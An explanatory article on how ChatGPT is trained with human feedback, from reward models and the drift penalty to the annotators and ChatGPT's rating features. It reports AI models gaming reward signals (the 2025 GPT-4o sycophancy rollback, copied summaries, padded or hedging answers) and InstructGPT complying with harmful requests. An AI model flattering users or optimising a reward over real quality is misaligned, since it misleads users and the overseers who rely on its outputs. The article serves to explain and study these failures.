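# How ChatGPT collects human feedback, and how raters' choices shape its behaviour

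## How people's judgments train a chatbot

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. By early 2026 it had more than 900 million users, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). It runs on a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. A model trained only to predict text is not a good assistant, so OpenAI trains it further on people's judgments of its replies. Paid annotators write, rank or score replies, and ordinary users click thumbs up or thumbs down or choose between two replies.

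Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It lets the people who judge replies influence how the chatbot behaves, sometimes in ways nobody intended. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) named a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a likely contributor to the flattery.

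### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with the model guessing the next word in a very large amount of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early guesses are close to random. After each one, the training software slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, and the guesses improve over millions of sentences. Since "right", "around" and "back" would all fit, the finished model chooses among likely words with some randomness. It can therefore give different answers to the same question, which people can later compare.

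This stage, pre-training, produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the base model Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

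Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. OpenAI set out the classic method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good replies themselves. It then trained the base model GPT-3 to reproduce replies like these, using about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types). This step is called supervised fine-tuning. The model is still trained to predict the next word, but on better-chosen text.

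In an O'Reilly article on post-training, Zhou describes fine-tuning as learning by imitation and reinforcement learning as learning from attempts that someone has graded. Imitation requires a person to write every example, and it shows the model only what to do. Grading covers the model's own replies, including bad ones. Because it applies to the whole reply, it can also take into account qualities such as tone or helpfulness, which don't depend on any single word.

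### Turning judgments into a reward

The InstructGPT annotators next ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four replies contains six comparisons, each a judgment that one reply is better than another, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Ouyang and colleagues gathered rankings on about 33,000 prompts.

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every reply the model tries, far more than 40 people could supply. The team therefore trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the annotators' choices. They built it from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the final layer, which picks the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model takes in a prompt and a reply, and its output, called the reward, estimates how highly an annotator would rate that reply.

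Annotators supply choices, however, and the reward is a number. The link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two replies to one prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. It gives 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as A's reward rises further above the other reply's. If 70% of raters prefer A, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and the reward gap is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.85. A 90% majority would correspond to a gap of about 2.2. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, rewards of 0.85 and 0 give the same prediction as rewards of 100.85 and 100. A reward model's score for a single reply is therefore not a grade on an absolute scale.

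Training penalises the reward model for giving a low probability to the reply an annotator chose. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model scores reply A 0.85 higher than reply B, the penalty is 0.36 when an annotator picks A and 1.20 when an annotator picks B. If seven in ten annotators pick A, the average penalty is lowest at that gap, so training moves the scores towards a gap that reflects the split. Real datasets seldom hold many verdicts on the same pair, so the reward model has to generalise from features that preferred replies share across thousands of prompts. Length or a confident tone can be such a feature as easily as accuracy.

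The formula turns a 70% majority into a gap of 0.85 whether everyone finds A slightly better but wavers, or most people firmly prefer A while a minority just as firmly prefers B. Disagreement on this scale is normal. The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four-fifths of their annotators and tested them on the rest, the models predicted the unseen annotators' choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the annotators in the training set. The reward models had therefore learned preferences that the group largely shared, though the group had only about 40 people.

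### Reinforcement learning and the drift penalty

The last step needs no new human labels. The chatbot writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this step when training InstructGPT.

Left to itself, the process can push the model into strange text that happens to score well, such as endless repetition. The usual remedy is a charge for moving away from the starting model, normally the one that fine-tuning produced. In words, training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drift. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives the standard form, here in slightly simpler notation:

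maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply that the current model π writes to it, π₀ is the starting model, and E is an average over prompts and replies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from π₀. It is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), the logarithm of the ratio between each reply's current probability and its starting probability. A reply that is now ten times as likely as at the start counts as ln 10, about 2.3, in that average. With the weight β at 0.1, the reply needs about 0.23 of extra reward to offset the penalty.

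The choice of β determines how closely the model's replies match the split in raters' preferences. In theory, the objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each reply is its original probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model produces replies A and B from the example above equally often, the ideal model with β at 1 gives A 70% of the time, the same share as the raters who preferred it. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of A rise to about 4,800 to 1, so almost every user would get A even though three in ten raters preferred B. Actual training stops short of the ideal solution but shifts the model in the same direction.

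Today's training process has more parts. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it fine-tunes ChatGPT's models on replies from people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, each with its own weight. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Software can check many mathematics answers, and language models now do much of the judging that people once did. According to Lambert, human preferences mainly influence style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

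### Over-optimisation

A reward model predicts people's choices imperfectly. At first, training a chatbot to raise its score from the reward model also improves the real quality of its replies. Past some point, the score keeps rising while quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised chatbot scores well on new prompts too, but a higher score no longer means better replies. Lambert's list of symptoms in early chatbots includes wordy, confident answers that help no more than short ones, needless apologies, and sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

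Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens at OpenAI when a chatbot is optimised too far against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, keeping the rest for testing. They then optimised a chatbot against the small models and tracked the large model's "gold" score, which first rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the chatbot's drift from its starting point, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where ln d equals a/b − 1, and training beyond that point lowers the gold score. Larger reward models and more comparisons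 raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

In these experiments, the popular drift penalty helped only as much as stopping training early. A run with the penalty stopped at a lower drift, but at any given drift its gold score was no better than that of a run without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, and Lambert credits the penalty with reducing over-optimisation even at equal drift.

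More comparisons improve performance, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the best achievable performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the drift allowed. Once K exceeds log M, allowing more drift doesn't improve performance. Even when K is not the limit, going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million only doubles log M, which raises performance by a factor of about 1.4.

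Both studies used a model as the judge, so they measure how far a reward model differs from the judge it imitates, not whether the judge was right. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will score the wrong answer higher, and more comparisons will only make it match that preference more closely. So it matters a great deal who does the judging and under what conditions.

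### Annotators and users

Annotators are hired workers. About 40 people, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, produced InstructGPT's training data after passing a screening test. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports, from an internal document, that by 2026 a single project could involve more than ten thousand contractors. Annotators mostly judge answers to other people's questions. InstructGPT's annotators had to infer what the person who wrote a prompt wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. Contractors in the more recent Project Lily can read whole conversations by real users, without the usernames. In both cases, annotators see little beyond the text, so they cannot tell whether a recipe worked or advice made things worse.

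Annotators are asked to apply someone else's standard, set out in written instructions, and have time set aside to do it. They are paid and may get more work, so they have a reason to satisfy whoever checks their choices, but not necessarily to find the better reply. Some annotators do neither. One contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

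Users rate answers to their own questions, so they know what they meant and why they asked. They may later find out whether an answer was right, but they usually rate it before then. They have no training or instructions. OpenAI asks them for a quick reaction during another task, and they are free to ignore the request. They often cannot judge accuracy well, since people tend to ask about things they do not know.

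Nobody pays users for this feedback either. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* tells users that sharing content makes the models "more accurate and better at solving your specific problems", but one person's click can hardly affect that. Users may overlook that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can send the entire conversation to training, even if they have opted out of training in general. It is unknown how much of this material OpenAI trains on. In its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on openness, scores the company zero on disclosing which usage data goes into its models.

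### Comparisons, scores and thumbs

The form of the question also limits what a judgment can convey.

| Judgment | What it records | What it cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two replies | Which one the rater prefers | Whether either is any good; the reason for the choice |
| Score from 1 to 7 | Roughly how good one reply is | A scale that all raters share; small differences between replies with equal scores |
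| Thumb up or down | That one reply pleased or annoyed a user enough to click | How strongly; how an alternative would have fared; what everyone who did not click thought |

Comparisons fit the Bradley–Terry formula directly. They also cancel out differences in strictness, since a harsh rater and a lenient one can still agree on which reply is better. But both replies may be wrong, and the preferred one only less so. Some annotation forms ask how much better one reply is. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used an eight-point scale in its early work, but still reduced each answer to A or B before training its reward model. When users make the comparison, the choice may be close to arbitrary. Lambert reproduces a pair of replies that ChatGPT once offered him, which are nearly the same in content.

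Unlike rankings, scores can show that every reply to a prompt was poor. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model only on rankings. They used scores, along with yes-or-no questions about matters such as invented facts and harmful advice, to evaluate finished models. Developers can also turn scores into comparisons by pairing a high-scoring reply with a lower-scoring one, but the comparisons don't record how good either reply was.

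Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry the least information of any feedback and are by far the easiest to collect. Some training methods can use these ratings directly, without a second reply for comparison. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is less informative because it may mean that the answer was right or only that the user liked it.

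## 2017 to early 2022: a small group of contractors and their instructions

OpenAI first used comparisons to train simulated robots and software that plays video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, another AI company, wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the software attempting it. They picked the better clip, called the two equal or said they could not compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds. The team used these answers to build a reward model, trained the software against it, and sent contractors new clips as the software improved.

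With 700 comparisons per task, the software controlled simulated robots nearly as well as software trained on the true score. Results were more uneven on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. In one game the software never passed the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, by judging 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour of their time.

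Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. They also saw an early sign that the wording of instructions matters. For a four-legged robot called Ant, they asked contractors to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright". The robot learned better from the contractors than from simulated judges who followed the true score exactly, apparently because of that request. The timing of comparisons mattered too. When the researchers collected every comparison from simulated judges at the start of training, software playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on endlessly.

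### Summaries that copied their source

Two years later, OpenAI applied the method to language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a version of GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3. Annotators hired through Scale AI read four texts by the model and chose the best. An earlier version of the task had asked for scores from 1 to 10, but good annotators used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed. When most scores were 7s and 8s, a careless worker could also pass the quality filter with a simple strategy.

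Two of the tasks were about style. The model continued a passage from a book, and annotators picked the most cheerful continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. Training took only 5,000 choices. In later tests, annotators preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's for 88% of passages when judging cheerfulness and 86% when judging description.

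The other two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and news articles, used 60,000 choices each. The trained model mostly copied, which the researchers had not intended. It took whole sentences straight from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They slightly preferred an even cruder method, using the first three sentences of the source, which beat the trained model by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

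Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. The first was that the instructions told annotators to mark down any summary with information that was not in the text, but gave no guidance on copying. A sentence copied whole from an article is usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries from the model trained on annotators' choices were accurate. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, only 8 and 19 were accurate.

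Accuracy alone does not explain why annotators preferred copied sentences to the work of human writers. The researchers' second explanation was that annotators may have worked quickly by mainly checking whether sentences appeared in the source, which is very easy to do. If enough annotators did this, training would have rewarded copying. The researchers inferred this from the results and did not report observing annotators at work.

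The way they collected the data made such habits hard to catch. Annotators judged the model's latest output during training, and their answers fed back into it almost at once. Scale AI had hidden quality checks, but by the time they caught a poor annotator, some of that person's choices could already have influenced the model.

A programming error in the same project showed how much a single instruction can matter. Annotators had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, even cheerful ones. One night, a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest possible rating while its text stayed fluent. By the time the researchers woke up, the model was producing only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

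### Closer supervision in 2020

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues kept the Reddit task but changed how OpenAI worked with annotators. They wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", but could not make enough comparisons themselves, so they hired annotators to judge as the researchers would.

The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early annotators before writing instructions for a larger group. They recruited this group through Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale AI and Lionbridge. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's account of the study, puts the total at about 80 contractors. Recruits received paid training, in which they sometimes learned straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. To stay on, they had to meet minimum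 standards for speed and agreement with the researchers.

OpenAI paid annotators by the hour, not by the summary, so skimming for copied sentences would not have earned them more, although a minimum speed ruled out very slow work. The task also discouraged skimming, because annotators had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. This brought out ambiguities they might have missed after reading the original. They then compared two summaries, using a nine-point scale to show how confident they were that one was better. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly from most to least important: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, brevity and matching its style.

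Annotators could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, at office hours and sometimes in one-to-one video calls. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show annotators where they had differed from others. They kept good annotators for the whole project and fired the weakest. They also switched from collecting judgments continuously to collecting them in large batches and retraining the models between batches, which made quality control easier.

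Agreement between researchers and annotators improved considerably:

| Study and task | Two researchers agree | Researcher and annotator agree | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: best of four Reddit summaries | 61% | 38% | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues: better of two Reddit summaries | 73% | 77% | 50% |

The raw percentages are not comparable, because guessing produces more agreement when there are only two options. A rough correction is to set the agreement expected from guessing at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. On that scale, researchers agreed with one another about equally in both studies, at 0.48 and 0.46, while their agreement with annotators rose from 0.17 to 0.54. The main text of the 2019 paper gives 46% instead of 38%, which would raise the 0.17 to 0.28, but the appendix gives 46% as the rate between pairs of annotators. The 77% from 2020 covers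 only summaries by one model, and Stiennon and colleagues estimated 73% for all the training data. With either 2020 figure, annotators agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

Annotators still agreed with one another on only 72% of the training comparisons. Researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, so discussion could settle many of the differences. Taking the majority view of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but OpenAI usually bought one judgment per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. Dropping the annotators who agreed least with others did not make the reward model more accurate.

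The 2019 annotators may have been skimming, since they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. In the 2020 study, copying the opening of a Reddit post scored poorly, which fits that explanation. But the researchers had also removed very short and low-quality human summaries from the Reddit data, so better judging may not fully account for the difference.

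On news articles, the closely supervised annotators still preferred the opening sentences to human-written summaries. The researchers examined 143 of these judgments and found 20 in which the annotator had rated the opening at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. The researchers generally agreed with the annotators' ratings. Some of the judgments that had seemed careless in 2019 may therefore have been fair, because the summaries were poor.

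The study produced 64,832 comparisons. After a model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained on them, annotators preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation, and about 70% for a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on comparisons.

Part of this gain came from length. Annotators tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the maximum allowed. OpenAI's adjustment for length lowered the larger model's result from 70% to 65%. The reward model was more biased towards long summaries than people were. In one test, annotators made small edits to improve summaries, and other people then compared the versions. When the improved version was shorter than the original, people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the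 time.

Better supervision of annotators did not prevent over-optimisation either. When the researchers trained a model too far against an early reward model, annotators liked its summaries less and less. The model summarised one post, by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics, as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

### Choosing InstructGPT's annotators

Raters can check a summary against its source text, but InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in early 2022, had to handle whatever customers typed. Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where software developers could try out OpenAI's models. OpenAI notified them there that it might train on what they entered. About 46% of the prompts in the ranking data were requests to generate text such as a story or an advertisement, 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for ideas, and only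 8% were chat. At least 96% of the data was in English.

Some prompts touched on sensitive subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues set candidates a screening test with four parts:

- Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political material. The researchers compared the flags with their own.
- They ranked several replies to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
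- They wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and hoped that this question would help it assemble a team with broad knowledge.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on each of the first two parts and an average grade of 6 on the third, but used their own judgment to make the final choice. Three of the four parts rewarded people for meeting the researchers' standards, so the test favoured candidates whose judgments were already similar to OpenAI's.

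Ouyang and colleagues kept the team to about 40 people so they could stay in close contact with contractors who did the work full-time. They answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. Nineteen contractors answered an anonymous, voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. The survey gives only a rough picture, since 22% is about four people and roughly half the team did not reply.

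### Writing, scoring and ranking

The annotators' first job was to invent prompts. Customers seldom gave plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI had no ready supply. Annotators made up tasks of their own, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and devised prompts based on what people applying for access had said they wanted to do. OpenAI used this material to train a first InstructGPT model, which it offered to customers in early 2021. Their prompts then supplied most of the later data:

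| Stage of training | Prompts from annotators | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on replies written by annotators | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Ranking, to train the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

The first figure overstates how many separate tasks the annotators invented, because OpenAI turned some of their instructions into several training examples each. OpenAI took at most about 200 prompts from any one customer, so that a few heavy users wouldn't dominate the data, and filtered out prompts with personal information.

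To rank the replies to a prompt, an annotator first read them one at a time. The annotator gave each reply an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it failed to follow the instruction, was inappropriate for a customer assistant, contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. The annotator then saw all the replies together and sorted them from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between replies of similar quality and left the tied pairs out of the reward model's training.

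An earlier form asked whether a reply was "potentially harmful". The researchers replaced that question with more specific ones because it made annotators guess how someone might later use the text.

OpenAI had annotators rank several replies at once to collect comparisons faster. To save money, it gave most prompts to only one annotator, so the data seldom showed which questions divided people. Ouyang and colleagues noted that having several annotators judge the same prompt could have identified cases where no single model would suit everyone.

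### One instruction, two targets

OpenAI asked its annotators to consider whether a reply was helpful, truthful and harmless. These aims can conflict, most obviously when a user asks for something dangerous, so OpenAI also told annotators which to prioritise. Helpfulness to the user came first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness came first in the final evaluations, because the researchers said this was what they "really care about".

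Suppose a user asks for advice on something dangerous, and the model produces one reply that gives the advice and another that declines. An annotator would tend to rank the first reply higher when labelling training data, but the second higher in the final evaluation. The reward model learned only from the training labels, so it would have given a higher score to the reply that evaluators were supposed to mark down.

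The evaluation instructions allowed an exception. A reply that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless could still win, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as medicine, law or a loan application. For borderline cases, the instructions told annotators to ask themselves which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant. In one example, a prompt asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and the reply was supposed to correct the false premise rather than say that the reason was unclear.

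Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had not used the stricter order in training because it would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. The right amount of refusal depends on the application, they explained, and a model might also learn to refuse harmless requests. They said that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually did what the user asked, even when this could cause harm. When asked to write toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic output than GPT-3 did. This is what one would expect from putting helpfulness first, but the researchers did not train a second model with the priorities reversed, so they could not measure how much that instruction contributed.

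The researchers suspected that another instruction had led InstructGPT to hedge even when the answer was fairly clear. OpenAI had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about what one does not know. The researchers thought that annotators had probably favoured cautious replies and that the reward model had learned to score them highly. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved, from the cannonball's density to its distance from the pumpkin, although the pumpkin would probably explode.

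OpenAI published its evaluation instructions, and other developers adapted them. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) drew partly on OpenAI's instructions but defined a helpful reply as "whatever answer you personally find more useful", whereas OpenAI's annotators had used their own preference only in borderline cases.

### What the annotators preferred

In the final evaluations, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. Both models had 175 billion parameters. When the researchers added examples of good replies to GPT-3's prompt, annotators still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Fine-tuning on human-written replies accounted for part of the improvement, and training on comparisons between replies added more. The final training run for the largest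 model needed less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

InstructGPT also became more truthful, although labellers had put helpfulness first when judging its training data. On tasks such as summarising, where a reply should use only the text supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. For most prompts, the accurate reply is also the more helpful one, so the order of priorities matters only when the two conflict. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3, but without that instruction the advantage disappeared. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests. Training on comparisons reduced performance on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of that loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training.

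In the main evaluations, the annotators who judged the finished model had also supplied its training data. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous" in 2019. It can show that a model has learned to please its annotators, but not that they judged what the researchers cared about. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group, which had contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. They also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time compared with 73%, so the screening had not produced an unusually like-minded group.

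This is good evidence that the model had learned more than the quirks of 40 people. It is weaker evidence of how other people would have judged the replies, because the second group came from the same recruitment firms. The researchers called the check an initial study and wrote that more work was needed on broader groups of users and on questions where people disagree about what the model should do.

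### Aligned to whom?

Researchers often describe training like this as aligning a model with "human preferences" or "human values", but Ouyang and colleagues specified whose preferences InstructGPT had learned. They named the annotators, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who worked for pay and followed instructions. They also named themselves and, by extension, OpenAI, because they had written those instructions and settled difficult cases in the chat room.

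Customers also influenced the model, because their prompts determined which tasks it practised. Their aims could differ from those of the people who used their products. The researchers gave the example of a company that wants users to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which the users may not want. OpenAI's customers were also not typical of the public. For most of the project they came from a waiting list, and the first names on it had come from OpenAI's employees.

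Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right one to learn from, and they thought no single system could be trained to match everyone's preferences at once. They suggested that developers might build models that different groups could adapt to their own values. They also suggested that when a reply could particularly harm a minority group, it might be better to give more weight to annotators from that group than to follow the average.

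## From November 2022: collecting ratings inside ChatGPT

Most of InstructGPT's training data was single prompts with replies. ChatGPT had to hold a conversation, so OpenAI needed conversations to train it on. OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch post that annotators had written them by playing both the user and the assistant, and could look at a model's suggestions while composing their replies. OpenAI converted InstructGPT's data into dialogues, mixed it with the new conversations, and fine-tuned a model from the GPT-3.5 series, the successors to GPT-3, on the result.

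For the comparisons, annotators chatted with the model. OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had annotators rank them. Annotators could judge each alternative against the conversation so far, but couldn't see how the conversation would have continued after it. The rest of the training followed InstructGPT's method, and OpenAI repeated the process several times.

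The launch post also listed faults. ChatGPT was often long-winded, which OpenAI blamed on over-optimisation and on annotators' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. When a question was unclear, it usually guessed what the user meant instead of asking. It also stated falsehoods that sounded plausible. One reason was that the ideal reply depends on what the model has learned, but annotators wrote replies from their own knowledge. A model trained to imitate those replies can therefore sound informed about things it has not learned.

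### Asking the public

OpenAI made ChatGPT free at launch and said it was releasing it partly to get feedback from users. It wanted reports of harmful replies in ordinary use, mistakes by its content filter, and risks it had not yet thought of. It also ran a contest for adults, with prizes of up to $500 in credits for its API, which developers use to build on its models. Entrants described problems in a form linked from ChatGPT. The contest ran through December 2022, according to *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features.

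OpenAI soon began using users' reports in training. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, it collected ChatGPT users' feedback on untrue replies, added comparisons labelled for the purpose, and trained reward models on both. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, these reward models made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to inventing facts. It is unclear how much the users' feedback contributed. A report that a reply is false shows where the model fails, but it doesn't supply a better reply for comparison.

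### Thumbs, second attempts and paired replies

Cooper and Zafiroglu recorded the interface in May 2023 and again in May 2024. In 2023, clicking either thumb opened a window for a written comment, with checkboxes for whether the reply was helpful, honest and harmless. By 2024, clicking thumbs-down brought up a set of ready-made categories instead of the text box. Categories are quicker to use and easier to count, but they steer people towards reporting problems OpenAI already knows about.

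Users who download their ChatGPT data receive a file of their ratings. *ChatGPT Export Format*, the guide to a program that converts these downloads, shows a sample entry with the IDs of the rating and the conversation, whether the thumb was up or down, and the time of the click. Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, another guide to the download, also lists text descriptions. OpenAI may store other data that the download doesn't include.

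Cooper and Zafiroglu found that users could not change a rating once they had submitted it, so someone who later learned that a reply was wrong could not take back a thumbs-up. In *User Feedback for OpenAI*, a post on the company's forum, one user complained that they could not tell whether a click had registered.

ChatGPT also collected ratings when a user asked it to try again. It asked whether the new reply was better than the first, worse or the same. This produced a comparison that allowed ties, usually from a user who had seen both replies. But people tend to ask for another attempt when the first disappoints them, so these comparisons probably include unusually many poor first replies. The new reply also always comes second, so a user who calls it "better" may be judging it partly by what the first one left out.

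By May 2024, ChatGPT also sometimes showed two replies side by side and asked the user to pick the one they preferred. OpenAI later used such choices in training GPT-4o. Google occasionally asks users to make the same kind of comparison in AI Studio, its site for developers.

OpenAI chooses when to ask users to compare two replies, so it can also get feedback from people who would never click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, though they may not have much to tell it. *Stupid Feature*, another forum post, describes two replies that differed mainly in a capital letter, and other occasions when both were wrong. *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* objects to narrow boxes that cut off long answers and to the lack of a comment field. These individual complaints don't show how often such problems occur, but a cramped layout could favour whichever reply is easier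 to read in a small box.

### What OpenAI may train on

The thumbs were still there in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* set out these rules:

| Type of use | May OpenAI train on the conversation? |
|---|---|
| Free, Plus or Pro account, default setting | Yes |
| The same account after opting out | No, with exceptions that include conversations the user rates |
| Temporary chat | No, unless the user saves it as a regular chat |
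| Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspace, or the API | Not by default |

To opt out, users turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". They keep their chat history, and the change applies only to new conversations. Voice chats and the wider working environment of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each have a separate control. A parent may control the setting for a teenager's linked account. Opting out doesn't cover sessions in Daybreak, an access programme for sensitive work, where OpenAI may still use content to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse.

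The exception for ratings covers the entire conversation, not just the rated reply. If someone discussed a medical problem, then asked for a soup recipe in the same chat and gave it a thumbs-up, that rating would let OpenAI train on the medical messages too. A version of OpenAI's policy dated 13 March 2026 explained the opt-out without mentioning this exception. Versions on OpenAI's help site from June onwards include it.

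Businesses have more protection, because the Playground shows a thumbs-down button only if the owner of the organisation's account has agreed to share feedback. Users who click it can then choose to send the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*.

People may also read the chats, as contractors on Project Lily do. OpenAI allows some staff and outside service providers to see users' content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. It may also send portions to outside firms for annotation. In its explanation of who may read chats, OpenAI doesn't state whether rating a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down lifts the opt-out for human readers as well as for training.

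Under these rules, OpenAI can learn from most conversations on personal accounts, whether or not anyone rates them. When users have opted out, it can learn mainly from the conversations that pleased or annoyed them enough to rate them.

### Who answers

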